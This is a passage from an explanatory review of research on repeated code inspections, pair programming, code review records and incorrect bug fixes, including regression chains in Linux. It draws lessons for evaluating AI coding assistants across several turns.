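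The developers at Bosch also had no reason to exaggerate, but El Emam and colleagues warn that a team behind schedule may be tempted to say it has found nearly everything. An evaluator could ask an AI assistant the same question after each turn, but would have to check its answers against known faults before relying on them, as the researchers did with the developers' answers.

### Reviewing the same code up to five times

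These methods estimate the defects left after one inspection. In *Estimating the Number of Faults Remaining in Software Code Documents*, Harel and Kantorowitz studied what happened when two people reviewed a module, the programmer repaired it, and the same two people reviewed it again. Of the human studies in this section, theirs most resembles a session with an assistant, because the same code goes through several corrections.

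The project was a driver for a communication device, with more than 10,000 lines of C. Its three developers each had over five years of experience. In each review, the programmer presented the code to the team leader and they read it together for about an hour. They wrote down the faults either of them found, and the programmer corrected the code afterwards. The next review usually followed a week or two later. Each round delayed the programmer by about a day.

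The coding and reviews took a year. Testers then worked on the software for 18 months while five customers built it into their own systems. Harel and Kantorowitz assumed that all the faults had come to light by the end of this period, so their totals are really minimums. They reported five modules:

| Module | Faults found in successive reviews | Faults found later | Estimate of faults left after the last review |
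|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14, 5, 3, 1 | 5 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 16, 5, 2 | 7 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 10, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 17, 5, 3 | 9 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 8, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 3 | 3.0 |

The reviews found 104 of the 129 known faults, or about 81%. The first reviews found 65, or half, which is a little below the 57% average that El Emam and Laitenberger give for inspections. The later reviews found another 39. Each module's second review found less than half as many faults as its first, and no fourth or fifth review found more than one.

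### The estimator and its assumptions

The estimates in the last column come from a simple formula. After *j* reviews, Harel and Kantorowitz expect the team to have found this share of all the faults:

```text
share found = j / (j + 1)
```

This gives a share of one half after the first review, two thirds after the second, three quarters after the third and four fifths after the fourth. Dividing the number of faults found so far by this share gives an estimate of the total. For Module 1, 23 faults after four reviews give an estimate of 23 / 0.8 = 28.75, and the true total was 28. The estimated number left is the number found so far divided by the number of reviews, here 23 / 4 = 5.75.

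Kantorowitz originally developed the model for several teams inspecting the same document. For this study, he and Harel replaced the number of teams with the number of reviews. The model assumes that faults are spread evenly between those a reviewer is certain to find and those a reviewer has almost no chance of finding. The average chance of finding a fault is then one half, so the first review finds half of the faults. Those left are mostly harder to find, so the second review finds only a third of them. The third review finds a quarter of those still left, and so on.

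If every review found half of the remaining faults, as in the two-rate model with a constant repair rate and no damage, four reviews would find 94% of the faults. Under the estimator, four reviews find 80%, nine find 90%, and 19 find 95%.

The formula also shows why a review that finds few faults is weak evidence that the code is clean. Harel and Kantorowitz stopped reviewing Modules 3 and 5 after five rounds because they expected a sixth to find only about half a fault in each. But the estimate for Module 5 was three remaining faults, and testers and customers later found three. Under the formula, a sixth review would find, on average, only a seventh of the faults that remained. Stopping may still have been sensible, since another review would have taken two hours of engineers' time and testing was still to come.

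### How far to trust the five modules

Harel and Kantorowitz say that the estimator's error was below 10% in every module from the first review and that it improved with each further review. Neither statement matches their own tables. For Module 3, where the true total was 19 faults, the estimate rose from 20 after the first review to 21.6 after five, so the error grew from about 5% to about 14%. For Module 5, the estimate after the first review was 16, 11% below the true total of 18. Most of the estimates were still close, which is impressive for a formula that uses only two numbers.

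The paper's goodness-of-fit test supports the formula less strongly than it seems to. Such a test gives the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed if the formula were correct, so a small probability counts against the formula. Harel and Kantorowitz report values below 0.05 for Module 1 and below 0.08 for Module 2, and treat them as evidence that the formula fits. They seem to have reported the probability of a closer match instead. The usual calculation gives about 0.95 and 0.92, so the data are consistent with the formula.

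The review counts also fit other formulas. If each review of Module 1 had found half of the remaining faults, the expected counts would have been 14, 7, 3.5 and 1.75. These also pass the test easily, with a probability of about 0.81. But this rule would leave fewer than two faults after four reviews, and testers and customers later found five. Those later faults are better evidence for the estimator than the test, because the test covers only what the reviewers found.

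The choice of modules is a more serious problem. Harel and Kantorowitz picked five especially critical modules that were large and had gone through several reviews. The team had decided whether to review a module again partly by how many faults the last review had found. If the first review of a module found almost nothing, the module would probably not have entered the study, even if that review had missed many faults. The most important modules also received the most reviews, so they may have had more careful programmers or reviewers.

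Harel and Kantorowitz also applied the formula to five C programs from another researcher's experiment, in which several people had inspected each program once. They averaged the results of every possible pair of inspectors. The estimates ranged from 21% too low to 23% too high. This suggests the formula can give a rough total for other code, but these results can't show whether the curve holds over several rounds, because nobody repaired the programs and inspected them again.

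### Does repairing the code first help the next inspection?

In Harel and Kantorowitz's project, the programmer always repaired the code between reviews. The later reviews might have found more faults because the code was cleaner, as the researchers suggest, or because the reviewers looked again after a week's break. Separating these explanations would require some teams to review unrepaired code a second time.

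Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, made this comparison on a real project at Lucent Technologies. The developers were writing a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run, for people who programmed telephone switches. Over 18 months, the researchers followed 88 inspections of new C++ code. They drew the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers and randomly assigned each piece of code to an arrangement:

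| Reviewers per team, besides the author | One session | Two sessions, repair between | Two sessions, no repair between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| 2 | 26 | 4 | 15 |
| 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

No reviewer served on both teams for the same code. When there was no repair, the two teams read the same version and could work in either order or at the same time. When there was a repair, the author had to correct everything the first team found before the second team started.

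Teams of two found more defects than single reviewers, but teams of four did no better than teams of two. Two reviewers found about as many defects in separate sessions as in one session together, and four reviewers found about as many in two sessions of two as in one session of four.

When Porter and colleagues compared only inspections from the same period, repairing defects between sessions made no difference to the number that teams of two found. Repairs had seemed to help because the researchers used them only in the early part of the project, when inspectors were finding more defects under every arrangement. The median was 18 defects per thousand lines in the first phase and 10 in the second.

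Repairs between sessions delayed inspections by teams of two. The median time from the request for an inspection to the last meeting was 20 working days with a repair, compared with about 10 for the other arrangements. There was no such difference for single reviewers. Authors also complained that they were doing twice as much work and had to schedule repairs they would normally have left for a quiet period. Early in 1995, the project dropped both arrangements with repairs.

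This is why there were only nine inspections with repairs, five by single reviewers and four by teams of two. Porter and colleagues had calculated that five inspections per arrangement could be enough to detect a fairly small difference, depending on how much the number of defects varied between pieces of code. They advise caution about their result. Nine inspections are enough to show that repairs don't guarantee a large improvement, but not to rule out a modest one.

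The inspections without repairs suggest why the benefit was small. A repair saves the second team from finding the same defects again, but the two teams found almost none in common even when they read the same code. The researchers also couldn't use capture-recapture, because inspectors often listed completely different defects. They measured defects found per thousand lines instead, so they could compare the arrangements but couldn't estimate what share of the defects any of them had caught.

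The researchers were also strict about what counted as a defect. They sorted every issue raised at the meetings after the code's authors had tried to make the repairs. Only 18% were true defects, while 60% led to changes for readability or coding style and 22% led to no change. An evaluator who counts a reviewer's comments on an assistant's code without sorting them may therefore be measuring mostly style.

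Repeated inspection without repairs is a useful control for evaluating AI assistants. If a reviewer finds new faults after an assistant has revised its code, the evaluator can have another reviewer read the unrevised version. Faults found only in the revised version probably come from the revision, while the first review missed any that both reviewers find.

### Whether the repairs held

Capture-recapture can reasonably treat the faults as a fixed set, because both inspectors read the same version of the code. But Harel and Kantorowitz make the same assumption about code that changed after every review. A repair may fail or introduce a new fault, and they don't count either separately.

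Only the 65 faults found in the first reviews were certainly in the code before any repairs. The repairs may have introduced some of the other 64, and the counts can't separate those from faults that the first reviews missed. Suppose that two of the 14 repairs after the first review of Module 1 each introduced a fault, and that the second review found both. The record would show 14 faults and then five, but the first review would have missed only three of those five. The fall from 14 to five would then understate how well the first review had worked, and it would not reveal the two bad repairs.

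A failed repair is even harder to see. If the reviewers noticed it, they may have listed it as a new fault or as the old one again, and the published totals don't distinguish these cases. If they missed it, it may have become one of the 25 faults that testers and customers found later. The 81% is therefore the share of known faults that reviewers noticed, not the share that programmers repaired correctly. Porter and colleagues' comparison has the same limit, as it covers the defects found and the time taken but not whether the repairs worked.

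An evaluator of AI assistants can fill this gap using earlier versions of the code, which also help to recognise faults that return. When someone finds a fault, the evaluator can write a test for it and run the test on every version. If the test fails on all of them, the fault was there from the start. If it passes at first and begins to fail after the third turn, the third turn introduced the fault.

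## Controlled experiments on pair programming

Most experiments on pair programming give the same task to pairs and to people working alone, then compare the finished programs. Hannay, Dyba and colleagues (2009), in *The effectiveness of pair programming*, combined the results of 18 such experiments. They looked at program quality, duration (the time from start to finish) and effort (the total working time). A pair that finishes a task in one hour has a duration of one hour and an effort of two hours.

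This meta-analysis expresses each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much the results vary, so that it can combine studies that scored programs differently. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Pairs had a small advantage in quality, a medium advantage in duration and a medium disadvantage in effort.

Results varied widely between the experiments behind these averages. *Effects of Pair Programming at the Development Team Level* (Vanhanen and Lassenius, 2005) reviews earlier reports that isolated pairs spent from 15% to about 100% more effort than individuals. In experiments with whole teams, the difference ranged from 28% less effort to 9% more. Hannay and colleagues also found signs of publication bias. If experiments are more likely to be published when pairs do well, the true advantage is smaller than the published average.

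Task difficulty seemed to explain some of the variation. Pairs finished simple tasks faster, but their programs were noticeably worse. On complex tasks they wrote better programs and spent considerably more effort.

### Professionals who paired for a day

*Evaluating Pair Programming with Respect to System Complexity and Programmer Expertise* (Arisholm, Gallis and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment with 295 professional Java consultants, hired for one day. 99 worked alone and the rest in 98 pairs. They all made a series of four changes to coffee machine software that came in two designs. In the simpler design, a central part of the program controlled everything else. In the more complex one, many parts shared the work, so a programmer had to trace a task through several of them. Two reviewers independently checked every solution.

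The results appear in a set of lecture slides, Arisholm (2008), *Experiments on Object-Oriented Analysis and Design*. The percentages compare pairs with individuals:

| System | Duration | Effort | Share of correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both designs together | −8% | +84% | +7% |
| Simpler design | −20% | +60% | −16% |
| More complex design | +6% | +112% | +48% |

Neither the 7% gain in correctness nor the 16% loss was statistically significant. The 48% gain on the complex design came mainly from less experienced programmers. Junior pairs produced 149% more correct solutions on that design than juniors working alone, while senior pairs produced 2% fewer than seniors working alone.

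This result fits the pattern in the meta-analysis but isn't independent support, because the meta-analysis includes this experiment. Vanhanen and Lassenius found almost no correlation (−0.02) between the difficulty of a task and the extra effort that pairs spent on it. The effect of complexity is therefore plausible but not well established.

The researchers also didn't assign people at random to work alone or in pairs. The individuals took part in 2001 and 2002, and the pairs in 2004 and 2005. The researchers adjusted for differences in skill using a first task that everyone did, but that can't remove every difference between groups tested three years apart.

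Zieris and Prechelt also object that 93 of the 98 pairs had no previous experience of pairing. If pairing is a skill, a one-day experiment with beginners may underrate it. Vanhanen and Lassenius's project gives some support for this, since its pair teams spent 107% more effort than solo teams on the first four features but 5% less on the next six. But the recordings Zieris and Prechelt studied include a newcomer who paired well in his first session and people with years of practice who paired badly. Experience may therefore reduce the effort pairs need without reliably making them better at catching errors.

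### Requiring the same level of correctness

In many experiments, participants decide when they have finished. A pair may spend longer than an individual and stop with a better program, which makes their effort hard to compare. Müller (2005), in *Two controlled experiments concerning the comparison of pair programming to peer review*, avoided this problem by making everyone continue until their programs met the same standard. The experiments took place in 2002 and 2003 with 38 computer science students in Karlsruhe, and used the acceptance test and the much larger test set described earlier.

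Each student solved one problem in a pair and another alone with the help of an anonymous reviewer. The reviewer used a checklist to look for errors and ignored style. A review took about an hour on average, or 12% of the single developer's working time. Because reviewers were anonymous, developers couldn't ask what a comment meant, and one student complained that the comments were too vague to use.

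In the 2002 experiment, reviewer and author had both written a program for the same problem, and three students admitted to taking ideas from the code they reviewed. Müller dropped the affected results, and in 2003 he had only one of the two students write a program. That left 19 results from pairs and 23 from single developers:

| Measure | Pairs | Single developers with a review |
|---|---|---|
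| Average share of the large test passed when they thought they had finished | 54.8% | 42.4% |
| Average share passed after they met the acceptance standard | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Average total effort, in person-minutes | 547 | 512 |

Pairs cost 7% more, a difference that chance could easily produce. Müller concluded that the two methods cost the same when both have to reach a similar level of correctness, but the experiments were too small to establish that. He calculated that they had about a 70% chance of detecting a large difference and about a 34% chance of detecting a medium one. His averages and standard deviations give a rough 95% interval from pairs costing 20% less to a third more.

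The first two rows of the table may matter more to someone evaluating AI assistants. When the students declared their programs finished, they had tested each one and a second person had helped write or review it, yet the programs failed about half of the test cases on average. A typical program then went through two rounds of rework based on the failed cases (the median number of acceptance tests was three), and the average pass rate rose to about 97%. Failing test cases were therefore very effective feedback for problems of this kind. Müller had no group that worked alone without a review, so we can't tell from his results how much the partner or reviewer had contributed before acceptance testing. If an evaluator gives test output to one assistant and only a reviewer's comments to another, the evaluation may mostly measure the difference in feedback.

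The improvement also held up on cases the students hadn't seen. The shortfall was largest among pairs working on polynomials, who averaged 93.3% on the large test after each pair had passed at least 95 of the 100 visible cases. The gap was probably small because Müller had drawn the visible cases at random from the large set. A few hand-picked cases could leave far more untested.

### Two people working apart

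Even a clear advantage for pairs over individuals doesn't show that the partners corrected each other. Suppose a programmer working alone has a 50% chance of writing a correct program. If two people work separately, there is a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. A pair that succeeds 70% of the time would do much better than an individual, but slightly worse than two people who worked separately and submitted the better of their two programs.

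Researchers can compare real pairs with nominal pairs, which are formed by having people work alone and grouping them into twos afterwards. Balijepally and colleagues (2009) did this in a laboratory experiment with students, reported in *Are Two Heads Better than One for Software Development?*. The real pairs did better than the weaker member of the nominal pairs and about as well as the better member, on both simple and complex tasks. There was no sign of an "assembly bonus effect", in which a group outperforms its best member working alone.

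The same reasoning makes the pooled advantage in quality look less impressive. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the better of two randomly chosen people will average about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, which is more than a small effect. Pairs could therefore have achieved the advantage that Hannay and colleagues found because the stronger partner did most of the work, even if neither partner caught any of the other's mistakes.

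Partners who only tie with the better member may still have caught errors, but lost the benefit because talking took time. The comparison also puts real pairs at a disadvantage, since researchers identify the better member after seeing the scores, and that person may have been lucky as well as skilled. Even a tie is useful, because a real pair delivers one program, while someone with two separate programs has to know which is better.

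Participants' own confidence wouldn't be a safe substitute for that oracle. In his dissertation on the same comparison, *Task Complexity And Effectiveness Of Pair Programming*, Balijepally (2007) found that on simple tasks the best programmers in real pairs were more confident in their solutions than the best in nominal pairs, although the real pairs had performed no better.

The junior consultants are the best evidence here that interaction itself helps. Two separate attempts can at most double the chance of success, a gain of 100%, but the junior pairs gained 149% on the complex design. However, only 15 juniors working alone and about a dozen junior pairs worked on that design, so a few more successes or failures would change the figure a lot.

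A debugging experiment allows a more direct check because everyone started with the same faults. In *Solo Programming vs Pair Programming*, Zhao (2014) gave students in a systems programming course a small program with four faults and about half an hour to fix them. The 14 pairs fixed 25 faults, and the 14 students working alone fixed 16. Zhao concluded that debugging in pairs is more efficient.

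Zhao didn't use nominal pairs, but the published counts are enough to calculate what they would have achieved. The last column below is the average result of combining the solo students at random into 14 twos and counting a fault as fixed if either student fixed it:

| Fault | Real pairs that fixed it | Solo students who fixed it | Nominal pairs expected to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong boundary | 10 | 8 | 11.7 |
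| Wrong input format | 8 | 4 | 7.1 |
| Error in the logic | 4 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Wrong condition or operand | 3 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Total | 25 | 16 | 26.5 |

The apparent benefit of working together disappears. Two separate searches would produce about the same difference, 25 against 16, so that difference is not good evidence that partners help each other find faults. This control is generous to working alone, because it merges both students' fixes, and someone would have to do that merging in practice. The experiment was also small, and Zhao assigned whole lab sections to work alone or in pairs.

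Nominal pairs play the same role here as fresh attempts do in tests of AI assistants.

### Fewer defects before delivery, more after

Vanhanen and Lassenius ran a project in 2004 in which five teams of four students each spent 400 hours building an online casino. Three teams had to do all their development in pairs, and the members of the other two had to work alone. One of the pair teams gave up regular pairing halfway through without telling anyone, because its members thought it inefficient. The researchers left that team out, so the results cover only four teams.

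The teams recorded the defects they found after they considered a feature ready. Once they had delivered their systems, a researcher ran the same tests on all of them:

| Measure | Pair team 1 | Pair team 2 | Solo team 1 | Solo team 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features implemented | 20 | 12 | 25 | 27 |
| Defects found by the team before delivery | 19 | 9 | 40 | 21 |
| Defects found by the researcher after delivery | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
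| All known defects per feature | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.72 | 0.81 |
| Share of known defects found before delivery | 76% | 69% | 93% | 95% |

On average, the pair teams found 29% fewer defects per feature before delivery, but after delivery their systems had about four times as many defects per feature. The lower count before delivery isn't good evidence that they wrote cleaner code, because the number of defects a team finds also depends on how well it looks for them.

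Vanhanen and Lassenius added the two counts to estimate how many defects were in the code when the programmers first thought it was ready. By this measure, the pair teams made 8% fewer defects, but this is weak evidence because one of the solo teams had fewer defects per feature than either pair team. The difference is much clearer in the bottom row of the table, where both solo teams did far better than both pair teams. The measure in that row is close to Fagan's error detection efficiency.

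The researchers suspect that the pairs relied too much on the checking they had done while programming and so tested less carefully, although all the teams spent about the same time on system testing. With four teams, none of the differences was statistically significant. The researcher who tested the systems also knew which teams had worked in pairs.

### Following an error through a session

All these experiments mainly score finished work, and none reports how often a pair's correction solved one problem and caused another. In Müller's experiments, the software saved every version that a student submitted to the acceptance test, along with the results. Those records could show which test cases began to pass or fail after each round, but he didn't use them in his evaluation.

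In the experiment with professional consultants, each change built on the participant's solution to the previous one, much as each turn with an AI assistant builds on earlier code. Researchers could therefore have traced a fault from the task where it appeared to the end of the series. Arisholm's results combine the tasks, so they don't show whether pairs were better at repairing earlier mistakes or just made fewer of them.

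Zhao recorded the screens and voices of students as they looked for known faults, which is closer to what an evaluator needs. The analysis focused on how they searched. Nine of the 14 pairs worked mainly backwards from the program's output and fixed 12 faults between them, while the five that mainly read through the code fixed 13. After the session, the students answered questions about each fault to check that they had understood it and hadn't just fixed it by luck. The thesis counts successful fixes but doesn't report partial fixes or new faults.

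Zhao found little earlier research on how pairs debug, and none that compared pairs and individuals on the same debugging task. One of the few relevant studies, by Murphy and colleagues, analysed the conversations of five pairs of beginners. According to Zhao's summary, pairs who talked more attempted more problems, but pairs who solved more problems criticised each other's ideas more often. Criticism may have helped, or better programmers may have had more to criticise.

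Observers of professional pairs have mostly studied how partners communicate. *Qualitative Analysis of the Teacher and Student Roles*, for example, offers developers learning goals and warns them about bad habits. Zieris and Prechelt examined four sessions from a collection of more than 60, recorded at 13 companies, and looked for moments when a pair ran into trouble. In one session, a developer with six years of pairing experience spent two minutes looking for a way to make a form interactive and ignored every question his partner asked. He then proposed a plan, and his partner said "Yeah, sure" despite having no way to judge it. A second person's agreement therefore does not always show that they have checked the work.

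Recordings like these could fill the gap because they include sound and a video of the screen. A researcher could note when a mistake enters the code, who notices it and how long that takes, then test later versions to see whether the mistake stayed fixed. The companies' confidentiality agreements prevent Zieris and Prechelt from sharing the full recordings, so other researchers would probably have to make their own.

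## Project records of reviews and fixes that failed

Software projects often keep every version of their code, along with review comments and bug reports. Researchers can use these records to follow a correction for months or years, which is longer than most experiments last. But developers don't write the records for research, so researchers have to work out which comments were about faults and which changes caused later bugs.

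### What reviewers find

Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, studied nine reviews at an engineering software company and 23 by groups of students. They counted as a defect anything the review team agreed was a departure from quality. This included functional defects, which may make the program fail when it runs, and evolvability defects, such as an unclear name or a misleading comment, which make the code harder to understand or change.

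*Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) compared the code before and after each round of review, because a reviewer's comment doesn't always lead to a change. Beller and colleagues considered more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review their code, but found only two that reviewed every change: ConQAT, which monitors software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates molecules. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird) sorted 570 comments from Microsoft's review tool by topic.

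| Reviews | What the researchers counted | Share concerning function or defects |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering company | Findings, without false alarms | 23% |
| Student groups | Findings, without false alarms | 15% |
| ConQAT, random sample | Changes made during review | 19% |
| ConQAT, most recent tasks | Changes made during review | About 25% |
| GROMACS | Changes made during review | 31% |
| Microsoft | All comments in the sampled discussions | 14% |

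The Microsoft figure is low partly because the total includes questions about the code and other discussion. There were 78 comments about defects and 165 about other improvements to the code, so defects made up 32% of these two groups. In all three studies, reviewers dealt with maintainability at least twice as often as with function. The true share for function may be even lower, because Mäntylä and Lassenius classified doubtful cases as functional, as did Beller and colleagues.

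These shares don't measure how many of the faults in the code the reviewers caught. If a reviewer reports three functional faults and nine unclear names, the functional share is 25% whether the code contained three functional faults or thirty. The programmers in Mäntylä and Lassenius's study had also tested their code before the review, which left fewer functional faults to find.

Bacchelli and Bird give better reasons to think reviewers miss important faults. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 concerned logic, and most of these were about simple mistakes, such as overlooking a special case. Some developers complained in interviews that reviewers looked for formatting errors because they were easy to find. Yet 44% of the 873 programmers surveyed gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. Bacchelli and Bird warn teams against relying on review to catch deep or subtle problems.

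They think the main obstacle is that reviewers don't understand the code well enough. In the survey, 91% of programmers said unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which programmers described as more detailed and more likely to uncover subtle defects.

Comments about maintainability still matter when the code will be changed again. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite two experiments in which fixing errors took 36% and 28% longer in a badly structured system than in a well-structured one with the same functions. An AI assistant that leaves code badly structured after one turn may therefore make later repairs harder, even if the code passes every test at the time.

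### Approval is a decision to stop

Most changes at Google needed little or no revision. Sadowski and colleagues examined about nine million changes from January 2014 to July 2016, with a median size of 24 lines. Fewer than 25% had more than one reviewer, and in over 80% the author sent at most one round of replies resolving comments. Similarly, over half of the GROMACS tasks and the recent ConQAT tasks passed review without any changes.

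Researchers count review rounds differently. Beller and colleagues count the first submission and its review as one round, so code that passes immediately has had one round, but it would have had zero iterations in the Google study.

Reviewers approve a change when they are satisfied with it, and they can be satisfied with code that contains faults, so quick approval doesn't necessarily show that most of the code was right from the start. At Google, usually only one reviewer has to be satisfied, and a fault that nobody noticed doesn't delay approval.

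*Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) examined half a million reviews and found that reviewers were more likely to accept a change immediately if it was small or its author had many previously accepted changes. Such changes may contain fewer faults, but reviewers may also check them less carefully. When Sadowski and colleagues asked Google engineers about a recent change, only two of the 44 who answered said that review comments had found a bug. The changes may have had few bugs, or the reviewers may have missed them.

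Sadowski and colleagues included only Google changes that had entered the shared code, so a curve showing the share ready for approval after each iteration would have to reach 100%. It would pass 80% after one iteration and then rise more slowly. The curve would look like the convergence curves described earlier, but it would show when changes were ready for approval, not whether they were correct. Similarly, an AI assistant's user may end a session because the code looks good, without knowing whether it is right.

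To find out which faults remain, researchers need later evidence from testing or use. *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two* (Bavota and Russo, 2015) cites research showing that parts of a program with a higher share of reviewed changes tend to need fewer fixes after release. This suggests that review helps, but those parts may differ in other ways, and needing fewer fixes doesn't mean that no faults remain.

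In ConQAT, developers made fewer changes during review to bug fixes than to new features. Beller and colleagues had already adjusted for the number of lines and files changed, so size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, although one developer attributed it to fixes involving less code. Fixes may need fewer corrections, or reviewers may scrutinize them less.

### Fixes that failed after release

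*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) sampled fixes for post-release bugs in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes, depending on the system, were incorrect and had affected users. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post summarising the study, reports that almost half of these incorrect fixes were serious enough to cause problems such as crashes, lost data or security holes.

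These rates are much higher than the 3% to 5% suggested by Gu, Barr and colleagues' figures for Ant, AspectJ and Rhino. But those are shares of all reported bugs, whereas Yin and colleagues measured shares of fixes. Operating systems may also be harder to repair.

Concurrency bugs were the hardest of the common types to fix, and 39% of their fixes were incorrect. These bugs depend on the timing of operations that run at the same time. Suppose two customers of the online shop buy the last item at the same moment. Both orders succeed because each checks the stock before the other reduces it. A programmer might prevent this with locks, which let only one order at a time use certain data. But if each order holds a lock that the other needs, both will wait forever. According to *Incorrect bug fixes*, fixes for concurrency bugs can easily cause this problem, called a deadlock, or reveal other bugs.

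Yin and colleagues found that the developers and reviewers of incorrect fixes usually didn't know enough about the code. Developers who had never touched the files made 27% of the incorrect fixes. This figure alone doesn't show that newcomers are more likely to make mistakes, because they may also have made 27% of the correct fixes. If they had made only 10% of the correct fixes, and 20% of all fixes were wrong, about 40% of the newcomers' fixes would have failed, compared with 17% of everyone else's. To tell whether an assistant does worse in unfamiliar code, an evaluator needs to count its successes there as well as its failures.

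*Incorrect bug fixes* gives two other reasons for the mistakes. Developers often work under time pressure and concentrate so closely on the reported bug that they don't check for other places that need the same fix, which leads to low coverage. Testers also concentrate on showing that the fix works and may not look for damage elsewhere, so disruption can go unnoticed.

*Repairing Deep Neural Networks* (2020) examined 100 randomly chosen fixes for deep-learning code suggested on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. In 29 cases, the fix solved the original problem but introduced a different bug. The researchers identified the new bugs from replies to the answers, so they would have missed any that nobody mentioned.

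These studies are several years old, and few newer ones exist. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025), which examines security fixes in Linux, notes that researchers have published little on incomplete fixes in the past decade. Most of that work concerns programs such as Eclipse and Mozilla, not operating systems.

### Regression chains in Linux

A fix for one regression can cause another, and the fix for that can cause a third. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, call this a regression bug chain. They collected 1,579 regression bugs from 57 versions of Linux and 2,630 commits, or recorded code changes, that had caused or fixed them. They drew a link from each bug to the commit that fixed it, and from each commit to any bug it caused:

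```text
bug 1 → commit 1 → bug 2 → commit 2 → bug 3
```

In a chain of bugs, for example, commit 1 fixes bug 1 but causes bug 2, and commit 2 fixes bug 2 but causes bug 3. A chain must contain at least two bugs and one commit that both fixes a bug and causes another.

One chain of fixes involved a table that graphics chips use to find data in memory. A change meant to deal with a problem in the computer's startup software made Linux crash when it tried to use table entries that didn't exist. Developers fixed the crash by restricting the table to a valid range on Intel's i915 and i945 chips. But this fix stopped Linux from detecting the table's size on i830 chips. The next fix corrected that problem but caused a third bug, which another change resolved.

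Fixing all three bugs took 290 days from the first report. The graphics driver's main developer wrote that he wanted to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". The first fix had apparently worked on the chips it was written for, so it would have passed a test run only on those chips.

Xiao and colleagues found 100 chains involving 133 bugs, or 8.4% of the regression bugs they had collected. The chains overlap, so these weren't 100 separate incidents. One group of 14 bugs and 12 commits accounts for 24 of the chains, because one commit can cause several bugs and each route through the links counts as a chain.

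Most of the chains were short. Half had three links, 45 had four and five had six. A three-link chain contains two bugs. A four-link chain usually does too, because it normally includes both the commit that caused the first bug and the one that fixed the second. The usual pattern is therefore one bad fix followed by a fix with no known regression. Long series of failed repairs, like the one in the graphics driver, seem to be rare.

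Of the 1,542 commits that fixed bugs, only 60 (about 4%) both fixed one regression and caused another. That rate is well below those that Yin and colleagues found. But Xiao and colleagues counted a fix as bad only if it caused another recorded regression, so they didn't count fixes that handled only some of the inputs that triggered the old bug and broke nothing else.

Among bugs from Linux version 2.6.24, those on chains took 2.4 times as long to fix as isolated regressions, involved 1.3 times as many developers and received 2.8 times as many comments. The fix time is the time from the first report to the last resolution, divided by the number of bugs, so it includes waiting as well as work.

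The bad fixes didn't necessarily cause all of this extra work. In 71% of the chains, the first bug took the longest to fix. Some bugs were probably difficult from the start, which made both a slow repair and a bad fix more likely.

Most bugs in the chains were in device drivers and other code that depends closely on hardware. Xiao and colleagues explain that developers have too few tests for such code and can't try a change on every device. In 83 of the chains, all the bugs were in the same part of Linux, so more tests of nearby code might have caught many of them earlier. But in 68 chains, the last bug appeared in a later major version than the first, and in 13 of these it was at least four major versions later. An evaluator who tests an assistant's fix only at the end of the session may miss damage that appears only after other changes or on other devices.

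### Missing links and unnoticed failures

To find chains like these, researchers need to know which change caused each bug and which one fixed it. Developers don't always record this. Xiao and colleagues cite an earlier study that could link only 46% of the bugs in an Apache project to their fixes.

Xiao and colleagues found many of the links by reading bug reports for phrases such as "first bad commit". When a report didn't name the cause, they sometimes traced the lines that the fix had removed back to the commit that had added them. This doesn't work if a fix only adds lines, as the online shop's check for an empty list did. They identified both a cause and a fix for 1,128 of the 1,579 bugs, or 71%.

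Missing links hide long chains more often than short ones. Suppose researchers have a 70% chance of finding each link. Connecting two bugs takes two links, one from the first bug to its fix and one from that fix to the second bug, and researchers would find both 49% of the time. Connecting three bugs takes four links, and they would find all four 24% of the time. Long chains may therefore be more common in Linux than they seem.

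Wrong links can instead create chains that never happened. Developers often find the change that caused a bug by bisection, which means testing a version halfway between a good one and a bad one, then halving the range until one change is left. In *How Well Industry-Level Cause Bisection Works in Real-World*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that only a third of automatic bisection results for Linux were correct. Most of the failures happened because the bug didn't reproduce reliably or the system misidentified it. Xiao and colleagues checked the reports by hand, which may have prevented some errors of this kind.

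Better links wouldn't reveal failures that nobody has noticed, but analysing the code can find them without a bug report. Kim, Sinha and colleagues (2010), in *Automated Bug Neighborhood Analysis for Identifying Incomplete Bug Fixes*, built a tool that checks fixes for Java crashes caused by using an empty value. It compares the versions before and after a fix and checks whether related empty values can still cause a failure. In the open-source projects they studied, many fixes were incomplete and might have caused crashes later.

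An evaluator who has saved an assistant's code after every turn can avoid the problem of missing links, but they still need a test that triggers the failure and may not think of one until much later.

### Using human fixes as a baseline

Experienced developers sometimes fix only part of a fault, move it somewhere else or create a new one, and their colleagues may approve the result. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a human would have left the code free of faults. An assistant that makes bad fixes may still do as well as or better than the people it is compared with.

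The published human failure rates depend on how people found the failures, so they can't be used as baselines without adjustment either. Suppose developers get 30% of their fixes wrong, but users notice only half of the failures. The project's records will show a failure rate of 15%. If an assistant gets 20% of its fixes wrong and thorough held-out tests catch every failure, it will look worse than the developers even though it fails less often.

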